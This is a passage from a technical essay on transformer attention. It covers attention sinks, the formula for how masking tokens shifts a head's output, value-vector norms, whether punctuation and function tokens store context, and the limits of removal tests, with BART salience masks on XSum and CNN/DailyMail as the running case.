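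Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that softmax weights sum to 1. When nothing in the text matches a query, the head's attention must still go somewhere, and the first tokens are suited to receive it because every later position can attend to them. Removing them removes a large part of the total that softmax divides by, so the weights on all the other tokens jump to levels that did not occur in training.

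*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this intuition for a simple task. Each sequence contains one trigger token, where the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. At every other position, it must output zero. In one-layer softmax models, as the error on this task approaches zero, the attention on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger.

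The reason is that a softmax head always outputs a weighted average of value vectors. To output zero while attending to ordinary tokens, it would need their value vectors to be zero, but then it would have nothing to average at the trigger. So it can solve both halves of the task only by putting its attention on a token without content. In deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer at some position. Ran-Milo also proved that a head can solve the task without a sink if its weights don't have to sum to 1.

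In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head of this kind in Gemma 7B. It responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token's value vector is the shortest of those they plotted, and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head adds very little to the hidden state unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

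Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks have a wider use in stopping a deep model from blending its hidden states until they all look alike. Longer texts and deeper models cause more blending, so the researchers predicted stronger sinks in both. In small models they trained, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and common when the texts were much longer. They also found that in Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80 percent of their attention on average was 46 percent in the model with 8 billion parameters and 78 percent in the one with 405 billion.

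They also trained small models with a start token always in first place. Removing that token after training eliminated the attention sink and raised the loss, the model's average prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a start token used whatever token came first as the sink, and their loss was as low as that of the first models with the start token in place.

The mechanism that produces an attention sink seems to vary between models. In Llama-2, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the first token's hidden state suddenly becomes much longer at the layer where the sink appears. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to three interacting components, and disrupting any one of them weakens, removes or moves it. Other models have sinks but lack one or another of these components, so no single mechanism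 can explain all sinks.

The harm from masking a sink varies too. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests on diffusion models, which fill in a whole text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Masking their main sinks caused only small losses. Masking sinks in a few of BART's heads also seems to do little harm, since Cao and Wang's masks on layer 1 very likely hid the start token and most full stops, and the CNN/DailyMail summaries still improved.

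### How far a mask moves a head's output

The change that a mask makes to one head has an exact formula. Let M be the masked tokens and K the tokens that stay visible. The attention mass on M is e, the sum of its weights, so the mass on K is 1 − e. Each set has a weighted mean value vector:

$$\bar v_M = \frac{1}{e}\sum_{j\in M}\alpha_j v_j \qquad\qquad \bar v_K = \frac{1}{1-e}\sum_{j\in K}\alpha_j v_j$$

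Before masking, the head's output is a mixture of the two means:

$$o = (1-e)\,\bar v_K + e\,\bar v_M$$

Masking sets the weights in M to zero and divides those in K by 1 − e, so the new output o′ is just the mean of the visible tokens. Subtracting gives

$$o' - o = e\,(\bar v_K - \bar v_M)$$

We can check the formula on the made-up example of tokens A, B and C from the background section. Masking C removed a mass of 0.090. C's value was 10 and the weighted mean of A and B was 1.27, so the formula gives a change of 0.090 × (1.27 − 10), or −0.79. The output fell by that amount, from 2.06 to 1.27.

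Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, prove the one-token case and use it to choose which token to delete from a key-value cache. Their formula for the size of the change is α/(1 − α) times the distance between the token's value vector and the full output o. This equals α times the distance between that value vector and the weighted mean of the others, because o includes the token and is therefore closer to its value vector by a factor of 1 − α. Zhan, Chen and Shang (2026), in *ResKV*, handle many deleted tokens at once by writing the omitted terms as two sums, one in the numerator of the softmax average and one in the denominator.

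A mask therefore changes a head's output little if the masked mass is small or the two means are close together. Low weights on individual tokens don't guarantee either condition. Suppose an article has 400 tokens and a mask hides all but 20 of them.

| | Diffuse head | Sharp head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each of the 20 visible tokens | 0.02 | 0.0475 |
| Weight of each of the 380 masked tokens | 0.0016 | 0.00013 |
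| Masked mass, e | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Weight of each visible token after masking | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Change in output, as a share of the distance between the means | 60% | 5% |

In the diffuse head, each of the 380 masked tokens has less than a twelfth of the weight of a visible one and would look blank on a heat map, but together they hold most of the attention. Masking them moves this head's output 60 percent of the way across the gap between the two means, compared with 5 percent in the sharp head. After masking, the two heads have identical weights, so the mask has in effect turned a head that averages over the whole article into one that attends to 20 tokens.

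If the 380 tokens have nearly the same mean value vector as the 20 visible ones, even the diffuse head's output hardly changes. This could happen if the visible tokens were a representative sample of the article, but it is less likely when a tagger has picked them because they differ from the rest.

Longer inputs make the problem worse. If the diffuse head read an article with 3,800 low-scoring tokens instead of 380, and all scores stayed the same, those tokens' combined share of attention would rise from 0.60 to 0.94. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of this in *AhaKV*. If queries and keys behave like random vectors, the expected spread of attention, measured by its entropy, grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Trained heads aren't random, and some stay sharp on long texts, but the calculation shows that greater length tends to spread attention.

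Ma and colleagues' argument that masking loses needed context holds only if the masked mass is large and there is a real difference between the means, in heads that matter for the summary. Measuring e in the 12 masked heads on XSum would be a simple first check. A value near 0.05 would mean that masking could lose little context. A large loss would be possible if e were near 0.60, though much of that mass could be on full stops.

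### Turning attention down instead of off

Some methods reduce the weights of unwanted tokens without setting them to zero. Suppose a method multiplies every weight in M by a factor a, between 0 and 1, and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Adding the natural logarithm of a to the scores before softmax does the same thing. The mass that remains on M is

$$e' = \frac{a\,e}{1-e+a\,e}$$

and the head's output changes by (e − e′) times the difference between the two means. With a = 0, this is the formula for a mask.

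| Factor a | Mass left if e = 0.05 | Mass left if e = 0.60 | Mass left if e = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.429 | 0.818 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.130 | 0.474 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the tokens' attention weights by 0.01 has nearly the same effect as masking them. In the diffuse head, it leaves 1.5 percent of the attention on the 380 tokens and changes the output 97.5 percent as much as a full mask would. In the sharp head, it changes the output 98.9 percent as much as a full mask. A method that keeps every token "available" at a hundredth of its weight therefore preserves very little context.

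Milder factors act less like a mask, especially where the unwanted tokens start with most of the attention. At e = 0.90, which is about the share that special tokens and punctuation have in Mutisya and Mugane's translation model, halving their weights reduces their attention by less than a tenth, because rescaling restores most of what the halving removed.

### Why the length of a value vector matters

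The formula for masking depends on value vectors as well as weights. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed how much information is lost when a heat map leaves out the value vectors. They treated each token's contribution to a head as its weight times its value vector, transformed by the head's output matrix, and measured the length of the resulting vector. Their main test used 992 Wikipedia passages and BERT, an encoder-only model with 144 heads.

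Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths was 22 percent of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. For most tokens, length was almost uncorrelated with attention weight (rank correlation −0.06). The correlation was −0.69 for the separator token that BERT places between passages and −0.25 for commas and periods. These tokens tended to have short vectors where they got the most attention, so the high weights and short lengths largely cancelled out. Earlier studies of weights alone had found that BERT attends heavily to separators and punctuation, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that it takes little information from them.

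BERT also seems to discount common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. A word's rarity in the training text had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and 0.06 with its attention weight.

The second test was on cross-attention in a German-to-English translation model, which is closer to BART. Kobayashi and colleagues guessed which German word each English word came from by taking the one with the highest score. In the best layer, attention weights gave an alignment error rate of 29.8 percent, and the length of the weighted vector gave 25.0 percent. The end-of-sentence token caused some of the extra errors, because it often had a high weight and a short vector. *Mask-Align* (2020) describes a simpler remedy that also improves the alignments, which is to ignore the attention weight on the source sentence's final punctuation.

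Two papers on translation suggest what this pattern does for the decoder. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) reports that when cross-attention goes to the final tokens of the source, almost no information from the source reaches the output, and the decoder relies on what it has already written. The choice of token is partly accidental, since one of the study's five models used the final punctuation mark where others used another token. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) adds that attention to these final tokens tends to rise when the next word depends mostly on the translation so far, as with a particle or the last piece of a word. If BART's full stops work the same way, high attention on them would often mean that the model is not using the article at that step.

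Masking an attention sink can change a head's output substantially even if the sink's value vector is near zero, because attention to the sink keeps the output small. If the masked tokens have a mean value of zero, the head's output is (1 − e) times the mean of the visible tokens before masking and the full mean afterwards. With e = 0.80, masking makes the output five times as long.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested this directly in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. For sinks with very short value vectors, setting the value vector to zero changed the model's final representations very little, but removing the attention to the sink was much more disruptive. Both interventions did substantial damage for a second kind of sink, which has a value vector of ordinary length and adds roughly the same vector to every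 position. The two kinds look alike on an attention map. Language models may have a different balance of the two, but the arithmetic behind the first result holds for any softmax head.

A salience mask on BART could therefore have an effect that neither Cao and Wang nor Ma and colleagues discuss. By hiding full stops and the start token, it may make the masked heads add several times more content from the article at each step. Whether that helps or hurts depends on whether the heads had been adding too little. This might explain part of the gain on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries copy heavily, but that is a guess. The effect doesn't depend on lost context.

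Methods for shrinking the key-value cache now often include value vectors in their scores. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) proposes multiplying a token's attention score by the length of its value vector (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). On 16 long-text tasks with two models of 7 billion parameters, this score beat attention alone in a wide variety of cases. Gu and colleagues use the squared length, averaged over neighbouring tokens to avoid leaving isolated fragments of text in the cache. *SelKV* (2026) also argues for a combined score, because a moderately attended token with a large value vector can matter more than a highly attended one with a tiny vector.

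These scores measure how much a token contributes to the output, not how much the output would change without it. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0, and the only other token has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5. The sink contributes 0, so its score is 0, but the output is 1 with the sink and 5 without it. Goel and colleagues' score captures that change because it uses the distance between a token's value vector and the output instead of the vector's length. When they added it to three existing deletion methods, results on the same kind of long-text tasks improved overall, by more than 30 percent for one method.

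The evidence is mixed. *KVCompose* (2025) found that scores based on attention alone were reliable when compared with scores that included the length of the value vectors, even though those lengths differed by up to a factor of about 100. One possible reason is that an attention-only score always keeps the sinks. Keeping them is usually right, although the score does so for the wrong reason, and a score based on length may discard them.

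### From one head to the whole summary

The masking formula covers a single head. BART then combines the outputs of all 16 heads in the layer, adds the result to the hidden state and rescales the sum. If the mask is in layer 3, nine more decoder layers follow, each with its own access to the article. A large change in one head can disappear before it reaches the output, because other heads supply the same information or because later layers make little use of that head's contribution. A change that does reach the output may still not alter the next word. If the leading candidate has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up has 0.02, a modest change leaves the choice the same.

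A small change can also grow. If the two most likely next words have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the summary may differ.

Barbero and colleagues derived an upper limit on how strongly a change at one position can affect another position after L layers. The first part of the limit is C to the power L, where C is the largest factor by which any layer can multiply a change. Over nine layers, a factor of 1.2 would multiply a change by about 5, and 0.8 would shrink it to 13 percent. The second part is the sum of all routes from the first position to the second, each weighted by the attention along it. Strong sinks make most of these routes weak. The limit leaves out how a change can alter the attention weights themselves, so it is a guide to what matters but can't predict the effect of a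 particular mask.

They tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracking the difference through the layers. With the start token in place, the change stayed fairly contained. Without it, attention became smoother and the change affected the hidden states much more. In a decoder-only model, then, hiding a sink can change the output of the heads that relied on it and also let that change spread further. BART's cross-attention is less exposed to this spread, since a mask there doesn't change the mixing within the encoder or within the summary's own self-attention.

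## What a masked token's position may hold

The main objection to Ma and colleagues' argument is that a salient word's hidden state reflects the words around it. In the article about the deaths on a beach near Lisbon, hiding "beach" and "plane" from the decoder doesn't remove the information that the encoder has already passed from those words to "girl". The argument therefore works only if the masked positions themselves hold something that the summary needs.

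That is possible, since several groups have found that language models gather information at commas, full stops and small grammatical words, tokens that a salience tagger would mostly reject. However, nearly all of that evidence comes from decoder-only models, where information moves between positions differently than in BART.

### Three places to intervene

A method can hide a token before the encoder runs, inside the encoder, or when the decoder reads the encoder's output. Hiding "not" in the earlier example, "The council will not close the library", shows the difference.

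Deleting "not" from the text removes the most information. The model loses the word itself, what other positions would have received from it, and what its own position would have received from them. Every later token also shifts one place earlier.

If "not" is masked in all twelve encoder layers, no other position can attend to it, so the hidden states at "close" and "library" contain nothing from it. The position of "not" still has its own hidden state, and the decoder can get the negation from there. If the mask starts only at the seventh layer, the hidden state at "close" may already contain the negation from the first six.

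A cross-attention mask does not change the encoder's hidden states, but it blocks the decoder's access to one position. That position holds whatever information remains about the word "not", along with whatever the encoder has added from the rest of the article.

| What happens to "not" | Can other positions reflect it? | Can the decoder read its position? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted from the text | no | no |
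| Masked in every encoder layer | no | yes |
| Masked in all 192 cross-attention heads | yes | no |
| Masked in 12 cross-attention heads, as on XSum | yes | yes, through the other 180 |

These answers follow from the architecture. They may also explain why BART's performance on XSum fell far more when Saito and colleagues deleted sentences than when Cao and Wang masked tokens, though the two methods also hid different content.

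In a decoder-only model, mixing and reading happen in the same layers, and no position can draw on later ones. The hidden state at "council" cannot reflect "not", because "not" comes later. The full stop is the first position after all the words in the sentence, so it is a convenient place to collect the sentence's meaning. It has no such advantage in BART's encoder, where every position can draw on the whole article.

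### How far the encoder mixes context

The objection assumes that the encoder spreads context widely. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) warn in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* that an input token and its final hidden state may no longer correspond, because so much computation separates them. They trained two small summarisers on CNN/DailyMail. The two differed only in their random starting parameters, and each had four encoder layers of eight heads.

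Most of the encoder heads seemed to attend to nearby words, and at least nine of the 32 consistently gave their highest weight to a neighbouring token. If every head attended only to adjacent tokens, information would move one position per layer, and BART's twelve layers could carry it at most twelve positions, about half the length of an XSum summary. This is an extreme case, because real encoders also have heads with a longer reach. But it suggests that a salient word's hidden state is more likely to reflect its own sentence than a fact ten paragraphs away, whereas Ma and colleagues' argument is about context from the whole source.

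BART's training also did not reward copying everything important into the positions that a tagger will later leave visible. The decoder could read every position during training, so a fact stored at a full stop was as accessible as one stored at "girl".

Baan and colleagues also found that some cross-attention heads attend more to punctuation, while others attend more to people, places or organisations. These patterns differed between the two summarisers. A head that attends more to full stops might be reading information stored there or using them as attention sinks, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

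### Sentiment collected at commas

The most direct evidence that models store information at punctuation comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia-2.8B, a decoder-only model, short stories in which one person who hates parties and another who loves them are both invited to a gala. Each prompt ends with one of the names followed by "feels very", and the researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

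Tigges and colleagues found that the attention heads that mattered for the answer attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about a person's preference ("John hates parties,"). This was still true when they multiplied the attention weights by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed, so the comma was not just an attention sink with a negligible value vector.

They then replaced value vectors with ones from a matching story in which the preferences were reversed.

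| Value vectors replaced | Fall in the score gap |
|---|---|
| Words and commas of the preference phrases | 75% |
| Words only | 38% |
| Commas only | 37% |

So the commas had about as much influence as the words. This test resembles a cross-attention mask in that it changes what later positions can read at the comma but leaves the words before it unchanged. However, Tigges and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed, so attention couldn't shift to other tokens. A mask shifts attention from the comma to the visible tokens, and if those include "hates", they could make up for some of the lost information.

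The punctuation also mattered more with distance. The researchers added irrelevant text after each preference, then divided the effect of replacing the full stops by the effect of replacing the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The trend would be important for news summaries, which draw on text hundreds of tokens back, if it continued over such distances, but four points from artificial stories aren't enough to establish that.

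A further test used real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. The researchers removed the component of the hidden states that represents sentiment, which turned out to be roughly a single direction in the vector space. According to the later version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent when they removed it from every token, and to 82 percent when they removed it from the commas alone. Guessing would give 50 percent. The commas therefore account for almost half of the drop in accuracy. The gap between the model's scores for the two answers fell by 71 percent when they removed the component from every token and by 18 percent when they removed it from the commas alone, so the commas account for only a quarter of that drop.

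Sentiment is close to a single number, from bad to good, so a comma's position could plausibly hold it. It is much less clear whether that position could also hold details such as who died, where and how.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found that models differ widely in how much they rely on the hidden states at punctuation marks. They fine-tuned three decoder-only models to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they set the hidden states at full stops and question marks to zero to see whether the model needed them. In a separate test, they set all the other hidden states to zero to see whether the punctuation was enough by itself. In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. The same was true of one of the 24 layers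 in a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, and of no layers in a Gemma model with 2 billion.

Part of the GPT-2 result probably follows from the design. The prompts end with a question mark, and a decoder-only model produces its answer at the last token, so that token has to hold the answer by the later layers. The results for full stops are more relevant here. GPT-2 needed them in its first five layers, although they weren't enough on their own. Chauhan and colleagues also copied the hidden state at the first full stop from one prompt into another and asked about a fact that only the first prompt contained. In the DeepSeek model, this transferred the fact in about 60 percent of cases at one early layer and about 20 percent at other layers. In Gemma, it had almost no effect. It therefore seems that only some models learn to store information at punctuation, and we can't assume that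 BART does.

### The function token hypothesis

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, hypothesize more broadly that the hidden states at function tokens bring together whatever in the context best predicts the next word. They use "function tokens" to mean very common tokens such as punctuation, articles, prepositions and conjunctions.

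To test it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features match a recognisable idea, such as Russia or speaking Chinese. The researchers ran 10,000 documents, about 5 million tokens, through Gemma2-9B with a dictionary of about a million features, and counted a token as linked to a feature if the token ever activated it. In layer 20, the full stop was linked to 51 percent of the features, and the ten most frequent tokens were together linked to 76 percent. For the ten tokens, the figure was 49 percent in layer 9 and 68 percent in layer 31.

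These figures favour common tokens because Zhang, Lin and Li define function tokens as the 122 most common tokens in a large body of text and count each link once, however often it occurs. A token that appears 200,000 times has 10,000 times as many chances to activate a new feature as one that appears 20 times. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of occurrences, which their main analysis doesn't do. The result does still show that a full stop's hidden state varies a great deal. Since the token is always the same, the variation must come from what surrounds it.

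They also suggest why models might learn this. A decoder-only model predicts the next token at every position, and the hardest tokens to predict are content words that follow function tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter model they trained, the average loss was 4.27 for content words after function tokens, 3.08 for content words after other content words, and 1.64 for function tokens after content words. Training therefore rewards the model for gathering context at function tokens. BART's encoder does not predict the next word, so it lacks this particular pressure.

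In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured stored context by training a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's hidden states across all layers. On Wikipedia passages, reconstruction worked best from determiners (words such as "the") and punctuation and worst from nouns, in every model they examined from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. This shows that those positions hold information about the preceding text, but not that the model uses it.

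They therefore also deleted such tokens from the input of four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the models' average accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong-4k, which scatters a few facts through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

| Deleted from the text | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
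| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stopwords (common function words) | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues interpret these losses as a sign that models store context in "filler" tokens. But losing stored context is only one of the effects of deleting tokens before the model runs, as the first row of the earlier table shows. Removing "of" and "to" may also change a sentence's meaning, and text without full stops differs from most of the model's training text.

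The GPT-4o condition should have controlled for changes in meaning, but on BABILong-4k, two of the four models did worse after its cautious deletions than after the removal of every stopword and punctuation mark. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 30.8 percent after the cautious deletions and 32.2 percent after the full removal. This is odd, because if the loss of stored context were the main cause of the lower scores, deleting more of these tokens should lower them further.

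### Adding commas and adding attention

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether function tokens pass context along and whether more attention to them would help. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on Wikipedia passages of at most 512 tokens. Most tests used up to 100 passages, with 2 to 10 repeats under different random seeds.

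They first replaced function tokens with line breaks and measured how much the probability of a later content word fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more harm than the control at 16 of 21 distances. Replacing punctuation never did more harm than the control in OPT or GPT-2, and did so at only one of 21 distances in the smaller Llama. Estimates from repeated runs of the same test also varied by up to a factor of two. The punctuation result is mildly reassuring for a mask that hides full stops, though the control is demanding because content words matter a good deal themselves.

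Next they inserted commas. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas still lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word, but by less than random content words did (0.007 compared with 0.029). The larger Llama's predictions seemed to improve. At 50 tokens, the commas raised the target word by 3,294 places in the model's ranking of about 128,000 possible tokens, compared with 280 places for random words.

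Dangal and Shakya credit the commas' position at clause boundaries, since commas at regular intervals worked less well. Their rule put a comma between any two adjacent content words, so it would also turn "heavy rain" into "heavy, rain". They acknowledge that they inserted the random words at random positions, so the comparison mixes the effect of the comma with that of its position.

In the attention test, adding a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of all function tokens, in every layer and head, raised attention to function tokens five positions back by 16 to 24 percent.

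| Model | Repeats | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | none that was significant |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2 | none that was significant |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2 | worse by up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | better by 2.8 points at 15 tokens, worse by 1.5 at 40, about zero overall |

The rise in attention is small given that adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by e², or about 7.4, before softmax rescales the total. In a single head, the rise would be only about 20 percent if function tokens already had around 80 percent of the attention. If they did here, they had little more attention to gain, which could explain the lack of benefit. Dangal and Shakya note that they confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens, and that two repeats are too few for firm conclusions about the Llama models.

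They conclude that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states compute, not because of how much attention they receive. But one position's hidden state can reach another position only through attention. A model that already attends enough to a comma may gain nothing from attending to it 20 percent more, and still lose something if a mask blocks that attention entirely. The result is a good reason not to treat attention as a measure of importance, but it doesn't show that masking function tokens is harmless.

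The last test bears on Dangal and Shakya's wider claim that the fall of attention with distance doesn't explain what models can retrieve. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. At 80 tokens, GPT-2 succeeded in 10 percent of trials, the smaller Llama in 58.5 percent and OPT in 84 percent. Between 5 and 80 tokens, attention falls by 92 percent in GPT-2, 90 percent in Llama and 82 percent in OPT, so the model whose attention falls least also retrieves best. This contradicts their statement that the difference between Llama and OPT is the opposite of what falling attention would predict. Better evidence for their wider claim is that Llama and OPT both did better at longer distances, where attention is lower, although the spacing between the facts changed with distance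 too.

### Background patches in image models

Vision transformers are closer to BART's encoder in one respect, because every patch can draw on every other. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes a few patches whose hidden states have much larger norms than the rest. A classifier given the hidden state of just one of these patches identified the content of the whole image much more accurately than one given the hidden state of an ordinary patch. The paper hypothesises that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store and process information about the whole image.

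These patches tend to lie in plain background, such as a wall or sky. According to the summary of this work in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), they did poorly on tests that required information about their own position or pixels, so the model had largely overwritten their local content. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these patches to a small set of neurons. They may store fairly crude information, since *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links their features more to structure and texture than to high-level concepts.

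Storage at positions with little content therefore doesn't depend on left-to-right processing. If BART's encoder also stored information at full stops, a salience mask would hide the whole-source context that Ma and colleagues have in mind. The parallel makes this possible but not likely. An image with a large sky has many spare patches, and the experiments on Gemma show that even closely related language models don't all store information at punctuation.

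### What would settle the matter for BART

None of these experiments used BART or XSum. Baan and colleagues studied a summariser, but they measured its attention weights, not what its hidden states contain.

The design that Tigges and colleagues used could help test what the rejected positions hold. In the 12 heads that Cao and Wang masked on XSum, one could keep every attention weight and replace the value vectors at the rejected positions with ones from an unrelated article. With the weights unchanged, full stops would still act as sinks, and any change in the summary would come from what the rejected positions held. Doing this first for punctuation and then for the rejected content words would show where the information is.

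A second comparison would measure the mixing in the encoder by deleting tokens from the article in one run and masking the same tokens in every cross-attention head in another. If deletion did much more damage, and the difference didn't come from feeding BART broken text, the visible positions must already carry most of the context. If Ma and colleagues are right, the cross-attention mask would also do substantial damage, and more on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail.

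## What a removal test can and cannot show

Both of these experiments on BART would be removal tests, which take away or replace part of the input or the model and measure how the output changes. Researchers often judge attention weights by such tests because the tests measure an effect directly. But the result can depend as much on how researchers remove or replace a part as on which part they choose.

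### Necessary and sufficient tokens

A set of tokens is necessary for an output if the model doesn't produce that output without it. It is sufficient if the model produces the output from that set alone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these ideas into two scores for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the text supporting each answer. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer y for the input x, and let S be the set of tokens:

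$$\text{comprehensiveness}(S) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus S)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid S)$$

Here x∖S is the input without S. A necessary set has high comprehensiveness. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score is better, and a sufficient set scores near zero. If a method ranks tokens instead of choosing a set, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the ranking.

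They also score random rankings, since removing half of a text usually does some harm whichever half it is. On a fact-checking dataset, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights lowered the model's probability by 0.037 on average, and removing random tokens lowered it by 0.034. The drop was 0.212 for LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. LIME has an advantage in a removal test because it picks its tokens in much the same way. Attention did better on film reviews, where the drop was 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random tokens. The attention weights came from a single attention step on top of a recurrent layer, so the figures may not hold for transformer heads.

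With a salience mask, hiding the rejected tokens is the same as keeping only the salient ones. The same score therefore measures both how necessary the rejected tokens are and how insufficient the salient ones are.

*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) applies both kinds of test to BART. In one XSum example, the article reports that "the prime minister" warned against a Labour victory in London's mayoral election, and BART's summary begins "David Cameron has urged Londoners". Xu and Durrett gave BART the summary so far and recorded the probability of the next word with different parts of the article available.

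| Next summary word | Source word tested | No article | Source word only | Full article | Source word masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | minister | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sadiq (first piece) | Khan | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| mayoral | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Khan | Jeremy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The source word "Minister" is nearly sufficient for BART to generate "Cameron", presumably because BART learned in training who the prime minister was, but it isn't necessary. The source word "Khan" is largely necessary for generating "Sadiq" but far from sufficient. "Mayoral" depends on the article but not on the one source word tested. Once BART has written "Sadiq", it can add "Khan" without any article. One importance score per source word can't represent all of these patterns.

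### Facts that appear twice

The earlier article that mentions twice that a strike is over could read: "The rail strike is over. Trains ran again on Monday after the strike ended. The dispute began in March." In this invented example, BART has written "Rail strike" and gives "ends" a probability of 0.90 as the next word.

| Sentences removed | Probability of "ends" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| First | 0.90 |
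| Second | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.90 |
| First and second | 0.10 |

The first two sentences each have a comprehensiveness of zero, but together they score 0.80. If we removed only one sentence at a time, we would conclude that nothing in the article matters.

Such leave-one-out tests are common for large language models. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends one to decide whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's training. Its rule attributes the answer to a piece of text if removing that piece causes at least an average share of the total fall in the answer's log-probability. If no removal causes a fall, the rule attributes the whole answer to training. For the article above, it would attribute the information about the strike to BART's training, although the probability drops to 0.10 when both sentences are removed.

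Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each piece by the information it adds to all the others. They prove that exact duplicates both score zero, and they count this as an advantage because repeating an instruction shouldn't make it more important. But in their own illustration, two people give a walker the same directions and only the first gets credit. They also state that adding redundant text leaves existing scores unchanged, which can't be true when the added text is a copy, because the original's score then falls to zero.

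Computing leave-one-out scores faster doesn't help with this problem. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates every score to a chosen accuracy, and the number of model runs it needs doesn't grow with the number of pieces. But even perfect estimates would give both strike sentences a score of zero.

The remedy is to remove sentences in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten sentences make 45 pairs and 1,023 groups in all. Xu and Durrett searched all pairs for the opposite pattern, in which no single sentence makes a word likely but two together do. In 6.0 percent of cases on XSum and 16.7 percent on CNN/DailyMail, a pair made the word's probability at least 0.5 higher than any single sentence did. They also found that once they removed many tokens, ranking tokens by the effect of masking each one alone worked less well than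 gradient-based rankings, as one would expect if articles repeat information.

A salience mask hides most of the article at once, so repetition among the hidden words can't conceal their joint effect. But a drop in the score doesn't show which of the several hundred hidden words caused it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model may do badly after a removal because the altered input is unlike its training data, even if the input has lost nothing useful. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for image classifiers. Their network classified 76.68 percent of intact images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained new networks on images altered in the same way, and those networks reached 63.53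 percent. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to avoid more than four fifths of the original drop.

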